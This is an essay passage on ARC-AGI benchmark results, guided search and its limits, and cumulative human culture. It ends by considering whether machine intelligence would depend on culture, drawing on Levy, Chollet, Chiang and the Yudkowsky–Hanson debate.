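The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. It also holds contests where programs run offline on limited hardware. The contest limit is $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each, according to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results the foundation announced on 4 December 2026.

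| Date | System | Puzzles | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3, 1,024 attempts | ARC-AGI-1 | 87.5% | about $4,500 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | ARC-AGI-1 | 93.0% | $1.88 |
| November 2025 | NVARC (contest winner) | ARC-AGI-2 | 24% | $0.20 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | ARC-AGI-2 | 84.6% | $13.62 |
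| December 2026 | Fields Model (contest winner) | ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% | about $0.42 at most |

For comparison, the average person who took ARC-AGI-2 solved 60% of the puzzles they tried, although panels of people solved all of them.

Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes another strong entry, which scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard. Several copies of an open-source language model each write and test programs, and a further step inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The run took at most twelve hours on four modest graphics chips. Frieder credits the score to many design and training choices rather than any single one.

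### Games that come without rules

A third version, ARC-AGI-3, takes away the simulator. A player sees a grid of coloured cells and a set of allowed actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal and has to work them out by playing. The score compares the number of actions a system uses with the number people need on their first try, so a system that tries everything scores badly.

The full ARC-AGI-3 test came out in March 2026. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that two of the best models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, still scored below 1% in May. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in a setup that preserved its reasoning between moves, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In December its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% and 100% in the same two setups. The best score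 in the standard setup was 81.2%, by Claude Fable 5.2.

Memory helps so much because a searcher that forgets which ideas it has ruled out has to test them again. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in an earlier model. OpenAI didn't change the model, but let it keep its reasoning and condense long histories.

The successful systems built their own simulators. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models write each game's rules as a program, test it against everything observed so far, revise it when a prediction failed, and use it to plan. This raised scores on the public games to about 99%, helped by a rule that reran low-scoring games with a second model and kept the better score. GPT-6 Astra did something similar without being prompted,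 inventing a shorthand for each game's objects and rules.

### What the costs show

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. By that standard, a high score that requires enormous amounts of computing is not general intelligence. Chollet, who was outside OpenAI, inferred that o3 searches through possible chains of reasoning in a way "perhaps not too dissimilar to AlphaZero-style Monte-Carlo tree search". Hanley, Tomkins-Flanagan and Kelly (2025) quote this remark in *Hey Pentti, We Did (More of) It!*, but doubt that such search yet gains much over longer training. They point out that one open model was claimed to match o3's predecessor, o1, without any explicit search.

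The foundation took a similar view of the 2026 results. According to Faisal, its team said that AI can now work exhaustively through open problems once they are formalised. On this view, the machine's brute force succeeds because people have already turned an open-ended problem into a well-constrained one.

"Brute force" is a misleading name for these systems' method if it means blind search. Greenblatt's 8,000 programs were a tiny share of the programs GPT-4o could have written, and half the time one of them worked. But a person who solves an ARC puzzle considers far fewer than 8,000 rules, so the model's guidance was much worse than a person's. The cost of a given score measures how good the guidance is, and the later figures show it improving. In ARC-AGI-3's standard setup, GPT-6 Astra cost about $48,000 to test at medium reasoning effort and scored 38.6%. At maximum effort it cost about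 $26,000 and scored 62.7%, because it thought longer about each action and needed fewer of them. It finished 96% of the levels in fewer actions than the median person.

Vahdati and colleagues argued early in 2026 that progress on ARC-AGI-2 came more from spending than from better reasoning, since programs within the contest's limits scored at most 24%. That argument is now out of date, because the December winner scored 91.25% on contest hardware. Still, the cost per puzzle leaves out the cost of training the model, and most of the leading programs build on language models that learned from vast amounts of human text. The 2025 winners also trained on hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report on that contest, concluded that the models' performance was limited by the knowledge they already had.

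In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that methods that use more computing have always eventually beaten methods built on human expertise. Researchers in chess, Go, speech and vision first tried to write their own understanding into their programs, which helped for a while and then held them back. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that keep improving as computing grows. He wanted machines that can discover things as people do, not machines that contain people's discoveries.

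AlphaGo Zero fits this lesson closely, and ARC fits it fairly well. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents an ARC solver with no neural network. The solver evolves short programs, using hand-written pattern detectors to guide the search. It scored 13.33% on public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 per puzzle, thousands of times less than the 2025 winner cost. Solvers with learned guidance scored much higher.

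Bennett accepts that more computing will eventually work, but objects that this claim depends entirely on the word "eventually". Learning by approximation needs a great many examples, and a new kind of problem has few by definition. He expects AGI to combine search, which is precise but slow in large spaces, with learning, which works in large spaces but makes errors.

Cheaper computing helps a search most when learned guidance has already narrowed the tree. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has been falling by a factor of 5 to 13 each year. Even at the faster rate, an unguided chess search on a fixed budget could look less than one move further ahead each year.

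### Where guided search fails

Go and the ARC puzzles both allow a quick check of whether an attempt succeeded, unlike many other problems. A model can propose a thousand drugs in an afternoon, but finding out whether one works takes a clinical trial lasting years. Some problems, such as how best to run a school, have no agreed test.

An unreliable check causes a different problem. Suppose one candidate in a million is right, and the check passes every right answer but also one wrong answer in a thousand. It will then pass about a thousand wrong answers for each right one, and a longer search won't improve that ratio. If better guidance makes one candidate in ten right, the same check passes more than a hundred right answers for each wrong one. So a check that is useless for a blind search can be good enough for a well-guided one. A search that optimises hard to pass a flawed check may also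 find candidates that pass only because of the flaw.

A program also needs feedback to learn which moves are promising. AlphaGo Zero received no score until the end of each game, but one side won every game, even when both played at random. It could learn to recognise winning positions near the end, then positions that led to those, and so on back to the opening. With a combination lock that never clicks, every wrong combination gives the same result, so a program has nothing to learn from. DeepMind's 2015 program for Atari games had a similar problem with *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player has to make a long series of correct moves before scoring any points. It scored zero, though it beat people at many other games. Later programs solved the problem by returning to promising situations and exploring from there.

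Finally, a search needs a way to test actions without carrying them out. DeepMind's MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, learned to predict the consequences of its moves instead of using the rules to work them out, and the ARC-AGI-3 systems wrote their own simulators. But those games are small and follow fixed rules, and a wrong guess wastes only a few moves. If its errors are independent, a learned simulator that is 99% accurate at each step has only a 37% chance of getting a hundred steps right in a row. Nobody has a simulator anywhere near that accurate for an economy or a human body, and experimenting on the real thing is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. People face the same difficulty, but they rarely start such experiments from nothing, because others have already tried many of the possibilities and told them what happened.

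## How much of human ability comes from culture

A culture can divide a long search among many people over many generations. Each person starts from the best method they have seen, tries a few variations and passes on what works. Nobody has to cover more than a small part of the search space or repeat earlier work. Premise 3 of the argument, that people cope with hard problems by inheriting solutions, depends on how much of human ability comes from this process, called cumulative culture, and how much comes from the brain each person is born with.

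### Sequences too long to discover alone

In *The Human Evolutionary Transition* (2023), Magnus Enquist, Stefano Ghirlanda and Johan Lind explain why animals rarely learn long sequences of actions. Animals learn mostly by association, so an action that leads to food becomes more likely in future. If the food comes only at the end of a sequence, an animal has to complete the whole sequence by luck before it can learn anything. With ten possible actions, it needs 1,000 attempts on average to complete a particular sequence of three, and a million for a sequence of six. At one attempt a minute, three actions take 17 hours, six take nearly two years and ten take about 19,000 years.

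Animals do learn some sequences of actions. Rewards along the way help, like the clicks of the 20-dial lock, and so do inborn tendencies that limit what each species tries in a given situation. But these tendencies also keep animals from learning most other sequences.

People learn much longer sequences from each other. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) describes how foragers in Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, made bone-tipped arrows. The process had 14 steps and used seven tools, four kinds of wood and six other materials. Four of the tools were used only to make arrows. With only ten options at each step, there would be 100 trillion ways to go through the process. A child who watches a skilled arrow-maker can ignore nearly all of them.

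Watching helps only if the child remembers the order of events, and people are unusually good at this. In 2017 Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist pooled 108 experiments in which birds and mammals of 14 species had to tell sequences apart. Cantlon and Piantadosi report in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* that rats needed thousands of trials to do better than chance with two sequences of three items, while people were almost perfect after ten trials.

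Enquist and his co-authors think human culture became possible because people can remember sequences accurately and recombine them in thought. The archaeologist Sarah Wurz, reviewing their book, objects that they avoid relating behaviour to the brain, and so leave the general abilities on which culture relies a "black box". Their account therefore explains why people need culture better than it explains why chimpanzees don't have more of it.

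### A model of skill in a population

Copying does not automatically improve a skill, because most copies are worse than the original. Henrich's model gives the conditions under which a population gains skill or loses it. Each of *N* learners tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous generation, such as the best maker of fishing nets. The average skill, *z*, then changes in one generation by

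Δ*z* = −α + β(ε + ln *N*)

Here α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, so it is large for skills that are hard to learn. β measures how much the copies differ from one another. ε is a constant, about 0.577. ln *N*, the natural logarithm of the population size *N*, increases by 2.3 each time the population grows tenfold.

Henrich derives the formula by assuming that skill follows a Gumbel distribution, which has a peak at the most common value and a long tail of unusually good results. The average is βε above the peak, and the best of *N* people is on average β(ε + ln *N*) above it, so the best person is on average β ln *N* better than the average person. When people copy the best person, their most common result is α below that person's skill, and their average is βε above their most common result, so on average they fall short by α − βε. Δ*z* is the β ln *N* that the population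 gains by choosing whom to copy minus the α − βε that it loses by copying imperfectly.

Skill improves when Δ*z* is positive, which requires a population larger than

*N*\* = e^(α/β − ε)

If α/β is 7, the critical population is about 616, and roughly one learner in 1,100 surpasses the person they copy. If α/β is 9, the critical population is about 4,550, and roughly one learner in 8,100 does. A small population will therefore seldom include such a learner.

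This is a search in which learners produce variations on the best known solution, and the next generation selects among them by deciding whom to copy. Many of the variations are mistakes, but a larger β still speeds up improvement, because a population needs only one lucky mistake and can ignore the rest.

### The Tasmanian case

Henrich built the model to explain what happened in Tasmania. People walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and many kinds of net.

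Some of the difference seems to have come from losses. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago, fifteen stone tools for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago, and no bone tools from later periods. Fish bones also disappear from the Tasmanian record about 3,800 years ago. Stone tools improved slightly during this time.

Henrich started from an estimate of 4,000 inhabitants when Europeans arrived and calculated that a typical skill had about 800 learners. He left out children and older people, and counted only one sex because men and women did different work. According to the formula, 800 learners can keep improving a skill with α/β of 7, but a skill with α/β of 9 declines by 1.7β per generation. So isolation could have destroyed difficult skills while easy ones, such as making simple stone tools, continued to improve.

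Some archaeologists had suggested that the Tasmanians gave up fishing and warm clothing because these weren't worth the effort in their climate. Henrich answered by comparing the Tasmanians with the Yahgan and Ona of Tierra del Fuego, who hunted seals and birds in an even colder maritime climate. The Yahgan and Ona had bows, barbed spears, fishing nets and clothes made of several skins sewn together. Their population was at least twice as large as the Tasmanians', and they had never lost contact with the mainland.

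Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute both the history and the model. They accept that the Tasmanians stopped making bone points, but consider no other loss of an artefact certain. Bone points were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the broken end on a rough surface. The Tasmanians went on making woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which are harder to make. If isolation had destroyed the most difficult skills first, bone points should have outlasted the canoes. The fish bones are also doubtful evidence because, as Henrich acknowledges, they may have come from the stomachs of seals.

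Vaesen and colleagues object to the model because people don't all copy the best person. In many small societies, children learn mainly from their parents. The researchers found no link between population size and skill in simulations where everyone copies a parent or everyone copies the majority.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, reply that people usually combine these ways of learning. They start by learning from their parents, then switch to someone else if they see that person doing better. Henrich's original paper allowed for this. If a proportion *p* of learners copy the best person and the rest copy a parent, Δ*z* is multiplied by *p*. Skill then changes more slowly, but the critical population stays the same. This assumes that learners lose no skill when they copy a parent. If they lose as much as those who copy the best person, the critical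 population roughly doubles when half of learners copy a parent, because only half as many copy the best person.

The reply successfully defends the model but not the Tasmanian evidence. Henrich and colleagues left that evidence for a separate paper, saying that little in the theory depended on it. Tasmania is only one island, and its one undisputed loss was of a tool that was easy to make, so it is weak support for a theory about difficult skills.

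### Tests with other populations

Comparisons between societies give mixed results. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size together with at least one other possible influence. Two found that larger populations had more complex technology, and six did not. In four of the six, the only influence was environmental risk. The archaeologist Mark Collard, one of the critics, had himself found an effect of population size. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) compared 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger groups had more kinds of tool and more complex ones. This could instead be because people in larger societies tend to specialise, and a full-time blacksmith gets more practice.

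Henrich and colleagues object that most of the negative studies counted the wrong population. The model is about the number of people who learn from each other, and a band of 50 that often meets its neighbours may belong to a network of thousands. This is a fair point, but it makes the theory hard to test, because its defenders can attribute any mismatch to unmeasured contacts. The relevant population is also hard to measure. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* (2022) finds that effective size can be far below the headcount when many people learn from one person, and that it also depends on the shape of the network connecting them.

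Experimenters can control who learns from whom. In *Sociality Influences Cultural Complexity* (2014), Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues asked 100 people, divided into ten successive "generations", to reproduce a picture with image-editing software they had never used. Some saw the work and written advice of one person from the previous generation, and others saw those of five. By the tenth generation, the least skilled person with five teachers did better than the most skilled person with one. The experiment supports the mechanism in Henrich's model, but using unfamiliar software for an hour is very different from developing tools over thousands of years.

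### Two expeditions to King William Island

*The swashbuckling anthropologist* (Clarke and Heyes, 2016) summarises Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* as claiming that the products of cumulative culture, not the cleverness of individuals, allow people to live in so many habitats. Clarke and Heyes are sympathetic to this general view.

In 1845 John Franklin left Britain to look for the Northwest Passage, the sea route along the Arctic coast of North America, with two of the best-equipped ships in the navy. The next year, ice trapped the ships near King William Island. The survivors abandoned them in 1848, and all 129 men on the expedition died. The Netsilik Inuit had lived in the region for generations, hunting seals through holes in the ice, sewing clothes from caribou skin and building houses of snow. Roald Amundsen and a crew of six spent two winters on the same island from 1903.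 He learned from the Netsilik how to dress, drive dogs and build snow houses, and he then completed the passage.

Franklin's men had brains as good as anyone's and a strong motive to find food, but in two years they did not work out how to live there. Amundsen learned much of what he needed in about the same time, so learning from others was far quicker than discovering the knowledge independently.

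The two expeditions also differed in other ways. Land that supported small, scattered groups of Inuit might not have fed more than a hundred men in one place, whatever they knew. Many of Franklin's men were probably ill. Amundsen had chosen a small crew and had planned to learn from the Inuit. The story also doesn't show how the Inuit came by their knowledge, whether through generations of small accidental improvements or through people thinking hard about seals and snow.

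### Children, apes and bees

If culture accounts for most of the difference between people and other apes, young children should be much better than apes at learning from others but not much better at other things. Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007) by giving the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans.

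| Tests | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical (such as finding hidden objects and comparing quantities) | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Social (such as following a gaze and copying a solution) | 74% | 36% | 33% |

The cultural explanation predicts this pattern, but the comparison was not entirely fair. Human experimenters ran all the tests, so only the children were tested by their own species. The children had also received two and a half years of human upbringing, including language. Equal scores at that age do not mean that children and chimpanzees learn equally fast.

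Children also do better than chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys when a solution has more steps. In an experiment that Cantlon and Piantadosi describe, some of the animals learned from others to solve the first two stages of a puzzle box, but only the children, aged three and four, learned to solve the third.

Two experiments published in 2024 challenged the view, held by many researchers, that only people could learn from others something too difficult to work out alone. In *Bumblebees Socially Learn Behaviour Too Complex to Innovate Alone*, Alice Bridges and colleagues gave bees a box containing sugar water. To reach it, a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way and then push a red one. Colonies that had the box for up to 24 days never opened it. The experimenters then trained a few bees by temporarily adding a reward for the first step. Of 15 untrained bees that spent time with a trained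 one, five learned to open the box without ever receiving the extra reward.

In *Chimpanzees Use Social Information to Acquire a Skill They Fail to Innovate*, Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave 66 chimpanzees in a Zambian sanctuary a peanut machine. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, put the ball in and close the drawer. None of them managed it in three months. The experimenters then trained one chimpanzee in each of the two groups, and 14 others learned the skill.

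These results make it hard to argue that people differ from other animals only in having a special gift for copying. But in both experiments people invented the solution and trained the first animals to use it. The bees learned two steps and the chimpanzees a handful, and neither group improved on what it had learned. Cumulative culture requires a species to keep making such improvements, using each solution as the starting point for the next.

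### Shared information or individual reasoning

Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, take the cultural explanation furthest. They argue that human cleverness comes from communities sharing information over generations, not from "innate brainpower or raw computational capacities". On this view, a community is a "collective brain" that comes up with more new ideas when its members are numerous, well connected and different in how they think, because most inventions combine existing ideas. People often invent the same thing independently, as happened with calculus and the telephone, which suggests that the existing ideas matter more than any one genius. Culture also makes each person better at thinking by providing tools such as counting systems and fractions.

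They cite a study of American patents from 1880 to 1940 as evidence from modern societies. More populous counties produced more patents per person, and the effect was stronger where the population was more varied. Among people with the same surname, those in more varied counties also produced more patents. Inventive people may simply have moved to such places, so the researchers also looked at immigration unrelated to local inventiveness, such as immigration that followed new railway routes.

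But a community can be too well connected. If everyone adopts the first good solution, nobody develops the alternatives. Henrich and Muthukrishna give the example of electric cars, which made up over a third of the cars manufactured in the United States in 1900. They largely disappeared for a century after Henry Ford introduced a cheaper petrol car with a longer range. In terms of search, everyone began improving the same solution and left a better one nearby unexplored.

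In *The Cognitive Niche*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2010) gives the individual mind a larger role. He argues that people evolved to live by reasoning about cause and effect, cooperating, and exchanging knowledge through language, and that each of these made the others more valuable. Plants and animals defend themselves with poisons, speed and armour, which take many generations to evolve. People can invent a trap or a way to remove a poison within a lifetime, so they stay ahead of these defences.

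Pinker quotes a description of armadillo hunting by the Yanomamö of the Amazon. The hunters identified an occupied burrow by the insects around its entrance, filled it with smoke and sealed the other exits where smoke came out. When digging failed to reach the animal, one man knotted the end of a vine and twirled it down the burrow while the others listened for the knot through the ground. They broke off the vine, laid it along the surface to measure the distance, and dug in the right place on the first try. Pinker notes that the hunters inherited some of this technique and improvised the rest. He sees no need to give cultural evolution a primary role in explaining the human mind, beyond what people ordinarily call history.

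Henrich and Pinker both accept that people inherit knowledge and that they reason, but they disagree about where improvements come from. Henrich argues that within a few generations, people find most of the improvements they could make by ordinary reasoning and experience. After that, he argues, much of the improvement comes from lucky errors and occasional experiments. Pinker argues that people improve their tools mainly by understanding them.

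In *Causal Understanding Is Not Necessary for the Improvement of Culturally Evolving Technology* (2019), Maxime Derex and colleagues tested whether people can improve a technology without understanding it better. Participants moved four weights along the spokes of a wheel to make it roll down a track as fast as possible. They worked in 14 chains of five people. Each person had five attempts, and everyone after the first in a chain could see the previous person's last two arrangements. From the first person in a chain to the last, the average speed rose from about 124 to 146 metres an hour, close to the maximum of 154. But when shown pairs of wheels and asked which would roll faster, the last people in the chains did no better than the first.

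In a second version, participants could also pass on a written theory of how the wheel worked, but the wheels improved no faster. Most of the theories covered only one of the two relevant factors, and people who inherited such a theory explored fewer arrangements and understood the other factor less well.

The result supports Henrich, but François Osiurak and colleagues partially repeated the experiment in 2021 and found that understanding did increase as the wheels got better. A wheel with four weights is also a small search space that people can explore by trial and error. Scientists and engineers relied on theories to design vaccines and jet engines, rather than passing half-understood variations down a chain. But those theories are also part of culture, so modern technology is not clear evidence for either side.

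Pinker points out that people can develop a language without inheriting one from an established community. In the best-documented case, deaf children in Nicaragua with no common language came together in new schools from the late 1970s and created a sign language. No ape has done anything similar, so a great deal of the ability must have come from the children themselves. But no single child created the language. Its grammar became more systematic over a few decades as new groups of young children learned it from older ones and changed it, which is a form of cumulative culture.

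### A larger capacity for information

Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that evolution increased the amount of information the whole brain can store and process in a given time, and that this increase is enough to explain human intelligence without a special gift for social learning, language or reasoning about causes. If they are right, other animals should have some success at tasks thought to be uniquely human but learn more slowly and remember less, even when the task has nothing to do with culture.

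In one kind of experiment, an animal or child sees three objects and gets a reward for choosing the odd one out. Monkeys took 3,508 trials to reach 90% accuracy, and chimpanzees took 2,208. Children between three and five took 203, and six-year-olds took 96. Cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800. The objects were arbitrary pieces of wood, so it is hard to see how a specialised instinct could have helped. Culture may have helped, since children of these ages know words such as "same" and "different". Chimpanzees that have learned symbols for these two ideas are also better at comparing relations.

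Having more memory can make new kinds of thinking possible. Someone who hears the sounds A, B, A, B can notice that a pair repeats. Someone who can hold only three sounds in mind can't, because no pair repeats in A, B, A. Cantlon and Piantadosi used a computer model that searched for the shortest program that produces a given sequence. It found programs shorter than the sequence itself only when its memory could hold more than four or five items. With less memory, it could only store the sequence unchanged. Analogies and sentences with several parts also require people to relate about four things at once, which most children learn to do only gradually.

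The most direct way to separate the effects of brain and culture is to give an animal with a different brain a similar upbringing. Planer and Tennie (2025), in *Magnus Enquist et al.'s The Human Evolutionary Transition*, note that some human skills remain beyond even the cleverest animals after intensive training or a human upbringing. Cantlon and Piantadosi describe a comparison between a bonobo and a young child who had both learned to communicate with a keyboard of symbols. Over nine months, the child's average utterance grew from 1.9 to 3.2 units of meaning, while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.2. The bonobo understood much more than it produced, and could tell "put some water in the coke" from "put some coke in the water". It had trouble with requests that mentioned two objects together, such as one for both peas and sweet potatoes, which suggests that it was limited by how much it could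 keep in mind rather than by being unable to use word order. One bonobo and one child are a very small sample, but the result agrees with the wider record of language-trained apes.

Genetic evidence could help decide between this theory and Pinker's. Pinker predicts that natural selection favoured many genes with specific effects on intelligence, language or social behaviour, not only genes for a larger brain. One of his examples was *FOXP2*, which appeared to show signs of selection in humans. Mutations in this gene cause problems with speech and grammar. In 2018 Elizabeth Atkinson and colleagues examined it in a larger and more varied set of genomes and found no evidence of recent selection, although the human version does differ from that of other apes. Another of his examples, *ASPM*, fits the rival theory at least as well, because mutations in it produce an unusually small brain. Neither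 gene counts against Henrich and Muthukrishna, who also think human brains evolved, but mainly for learning from other people.

### How the explanations fit together

Henrich's formula can express all three explanations. Henrich and Muthukrishna emphasise *N*, the number of people who learn from each other. The larger memory that Cantlon and Piantadosi describe would reduce α, the skill that a typical learner loses in copying. The reasoning Pinker describes would reduce α further, because a learner who understands a net can correct mistakes made in copying it. For simple skills, as Henrich allows, learners may improve on the original so often that α becomes negative and skill increases in a population of any size.

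In the formula, lowering α/β from 9 to 7 reduces the critical population from 4,550 to 616, a factor of 7.4, and lowering it from 9 to 5 reduces the critical population by a factor of 55. A moderate improvement in how well individuals learn can therefore replace a very large number of additional people. But better learning cannot so easily replace a larger population when a skill is hard. If each learner copies one randomly chosen person instead of the best of many, the ln *N* term disappears, and any skill with α/β above 0.577 declines.

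For this reason, the share of human ability that comes from culture can't be expressed as a percentage. Franklin's men lacked the local culture, and the bonobo, despite having some human culture, lacked a human brain. Each lacked abilities that people with both take for granted. Premise 3 is right that people inherit most of the solutions they use, and that hardly anyone could rediscover more than a few of them. But someone had to find each solution first, usually by searching slightly beyond what others already knew, and everyone who inherits it needs a brain that can learn it.

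## What dependence on culture implies for machines

The evidence on human culture makes it plausible that a machine as intelligent as a person would achieve very little without access to anything people have learned. This evidence could support the conclusion that AGI is impossible, that a single AGI working alone would be weaker than people expect, or that AGI needs access to a culture, either ours or one that machines build for themselves.

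### Intelligence without culture

In *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2016) argues that humans succeeded mainly because of culture, and that greater intelligence may therefore give a machine less power than people fear. He thinks that people who expect superintelligent machines to dominate us wrongly assume that we spread across the planet by working things out, like the stranded astronaut in the film *The Martian*.

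Besides Franklin's expedition, Levy cites the explorers Burke and Wills, who died in 1861 after crossing Australia. Aboriginal people had given them cakes made from a plant called nardoo. The explorers later gathered and ground nardoo themselves, but didn't know to roast it first. Their version satisfied their hunger but deprived them of vitamin B, which probably hastened their deaths. Trial and error is little help with a mistake like this, because the food seems fine when you eat it.

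Levy also describes an experiment in which children and chimpanzees watched someone pull sweets within reach using a rake with its teeth pointing down. Many sweets slipped between the teeth. The chimpanzees turned the rake over, which worked better, but the children copied what they had seen. Levy infers that copying local methods served our ancestors better than trying to improve on them.

A machine might not need culture if it lacked the weaknesses that culture makes up for. For example, people rely on mental shortcuts partly because they think slowly. Levy replies that a faster thinker would still need some of these shortcuts. Even choosing a restaurant could involve the price, the weather and where you are going afterwards, and each of these raises further questions without limit, so any thinker has to ignore most of them. Other weaknesses may be useful in a group. Scientists tend to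 look for evidence that supports their own theories, but their rivals look for evidence against those theories, so the community examines both kinds of evidence.

Yet Levy sees nothing in principle to stop machines from having their own culture. People are physical beings with both intelligence and culture, so a machine could have both too. Machines might even improve on human culture by testing many variations in simulation. Levy therefore rejects the first conclusion and supports the second. He leaves the third open because he admits a superintelligence might manage without culture.

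Levy goes too far in claiming that our problem-solving would be little better than a gorilla's without culture. In the odd-one-out experiments that Cantlon and Piantadosi describe, children under six learned about ten times as fast as chimpanzees. Levy also expected machines to become generally intelligent first and acquire culture afterwards. He did consider a machine that learned human culture from digitised books and newspapers, but thought this would give it a lasting advantage only if the world stopped changing. Language models have since learned from such records. Their developers keep training new models on newer records, and many models can search the web, so the models' knowledge need not stay fixed.

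### Civilisation as the problem solver

In a 2017 essay, François Chollet argued that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, tools and institutions. He noted that children who grow up without human company do not develop human abilities, and that people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world. He concluded that no AI could build a better AI by itself, just as no person can, but he expected civilisation as a whole to create superhuman AI eventually. He was therefore disputing that a single machine could rapidly improve itself, not that AGI is achievable.

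The writer Ted Chiang reached a similar view in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (2021). He pointed out that even if a person with an IQ of 300 could make other people more intelligent, they might only raise them to 200. That would be an astonishing achievement, but the improvement would stop there. Chiang thought that technology advances much faster when many people have better tools than when one brilliant individual does.

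In his reply to Chollet for MIRI, Yudkowsky pointed out that Chollet's argument depends on the premise that no single agent can get much further with a problem than civilisation has. Chess and Go are counterexamples. Generations of players studied both games, wrote down what they found and taught it to their successors, and a single program then surpassed them all. Anyone who thinks designing AI is different has to explain why.

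Yudkowsky also questioned what we can learn from children who grow up alone. The visual cortex does not develop properly in the dark because evolution had no reason to prepare it for darkness, not because its design comes from light. In the same way, a child's need for company does not show how much of its intelligence comes from other people. People with very high IQs have almost the same brains as everyone else, so their limits do not show what a different kind of mind could do, just as the cleverest chimpanzee's inability to build a rocket did not show that humans never would.

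Yudkowsky also cites a game that Garry Kasparov played against thousands of people, who discussed their moves on an online forum with help from four chess masters. Kasparov won, and Yudkowsky concluded that human brains combine inefficiently because speech conveys so little information. But Kasparov had spent his life studying the same chess tradition as his opponents, so his victory doesn't show that an expert can do without what earlier players discovered.

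Go is a special case too, because its rules gave AlphaGo Zero a perfect simulator. Yudkowsky answered that civilisation also taught itself, since no aliens were there to help. But that took thousands of years of trial and error in the real world. He is right that a machine that needs some experience does not necessarily need a great deal, but the amount varies with the problem. He himself guessed that running AI researchers' minds a thousand times faster might speed up their progress only fiftyfold, partly because experiments would still take time.

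Under Chiang's argument, machines could also advance by working with many other minds, not all of which have to be human. A company can run thousands of copies of a model at once, although identical copies may contribute less than the same number of different people.

### Content or architecture

Yudkowsky had argued about the same issue with the economist Robin Hanson in a long exchange of blog posts in 2008, and they debated it in person in 2011. They disagreed about whether one AI project could suddenly outstrip the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could, because a few insights into architecture, the general design of a mind, might make a machine enormously better at thinking. Hanson thought that a mind's power comes mostly from its content, all the particular things it knows and can do.

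In *Debating Yudkowsky*, a summary of his position, Hanson attributed human success to insights accumulated through culture. He argued that culture is of little use until a species has enough of it, and then growth takes off, so people could have overtaken chimpanzees without a radically better brain. Modern science also needed only enough people in contact with each other, not a new kind of brain. Hanson added that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements by many people, which no single insight can replace.

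During the live debate, Yudkowsky argued that other animals had millions of years longer to accumulate useful content, but that humans overtook them because of a better architecture. Hanson imagined leaving a group of people with better-designed brains in a forest. He said the rest of us would still outcompete them because of everything our society has built up.

Some of their predictions are now possible to check.

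| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc, a database of facts that people entered by hand, a promising route to AI? | Yes | No | Systems that learn from data left it far behind |
| Would AI projects be able to share what they developed? | Yes, as their designs became more alike | Only with great difficulty | Most leading models use the transformer design, and methods spread quickly between projects |
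| Would powerful AI depend on much more computing power? | Yes | No, a 2008 desktop computer could probably run a human-level mind | The leading models need large data centres |

Hanson did better on sharing and computing power, and Yudkowsky on Cyc. The evidence on their main disagreement about content is mixed. Yudkowsky said in 2017 that AlphaGo Zero supported him, since it discarded all human knowledge of Go and played better as a result. Hanson answered that his view had always allowed for rapid progress by narrow tools. Language models, the most general systems so far, learned from an enormous amount of human writing, as Hanson's view would suggest. But they have a fairly simple architecture and absorbed knowledge from almost every field within months, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. Neither result shows whether a future machine could rebuild that knowledge without people.

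### Limits that machines do not share

Whether machines need culture depends partly on why people need it. Enquist, Ghirlanda and Lind argue that people need it because long sequences of actions take too much time and effort to discover alone. In *Sequences and animal intelligence*, Lind and Jon-And (2025) give the example of young wild chimpanzees, which take nearly four years to put together the five actions needed to crack a nut with stones.

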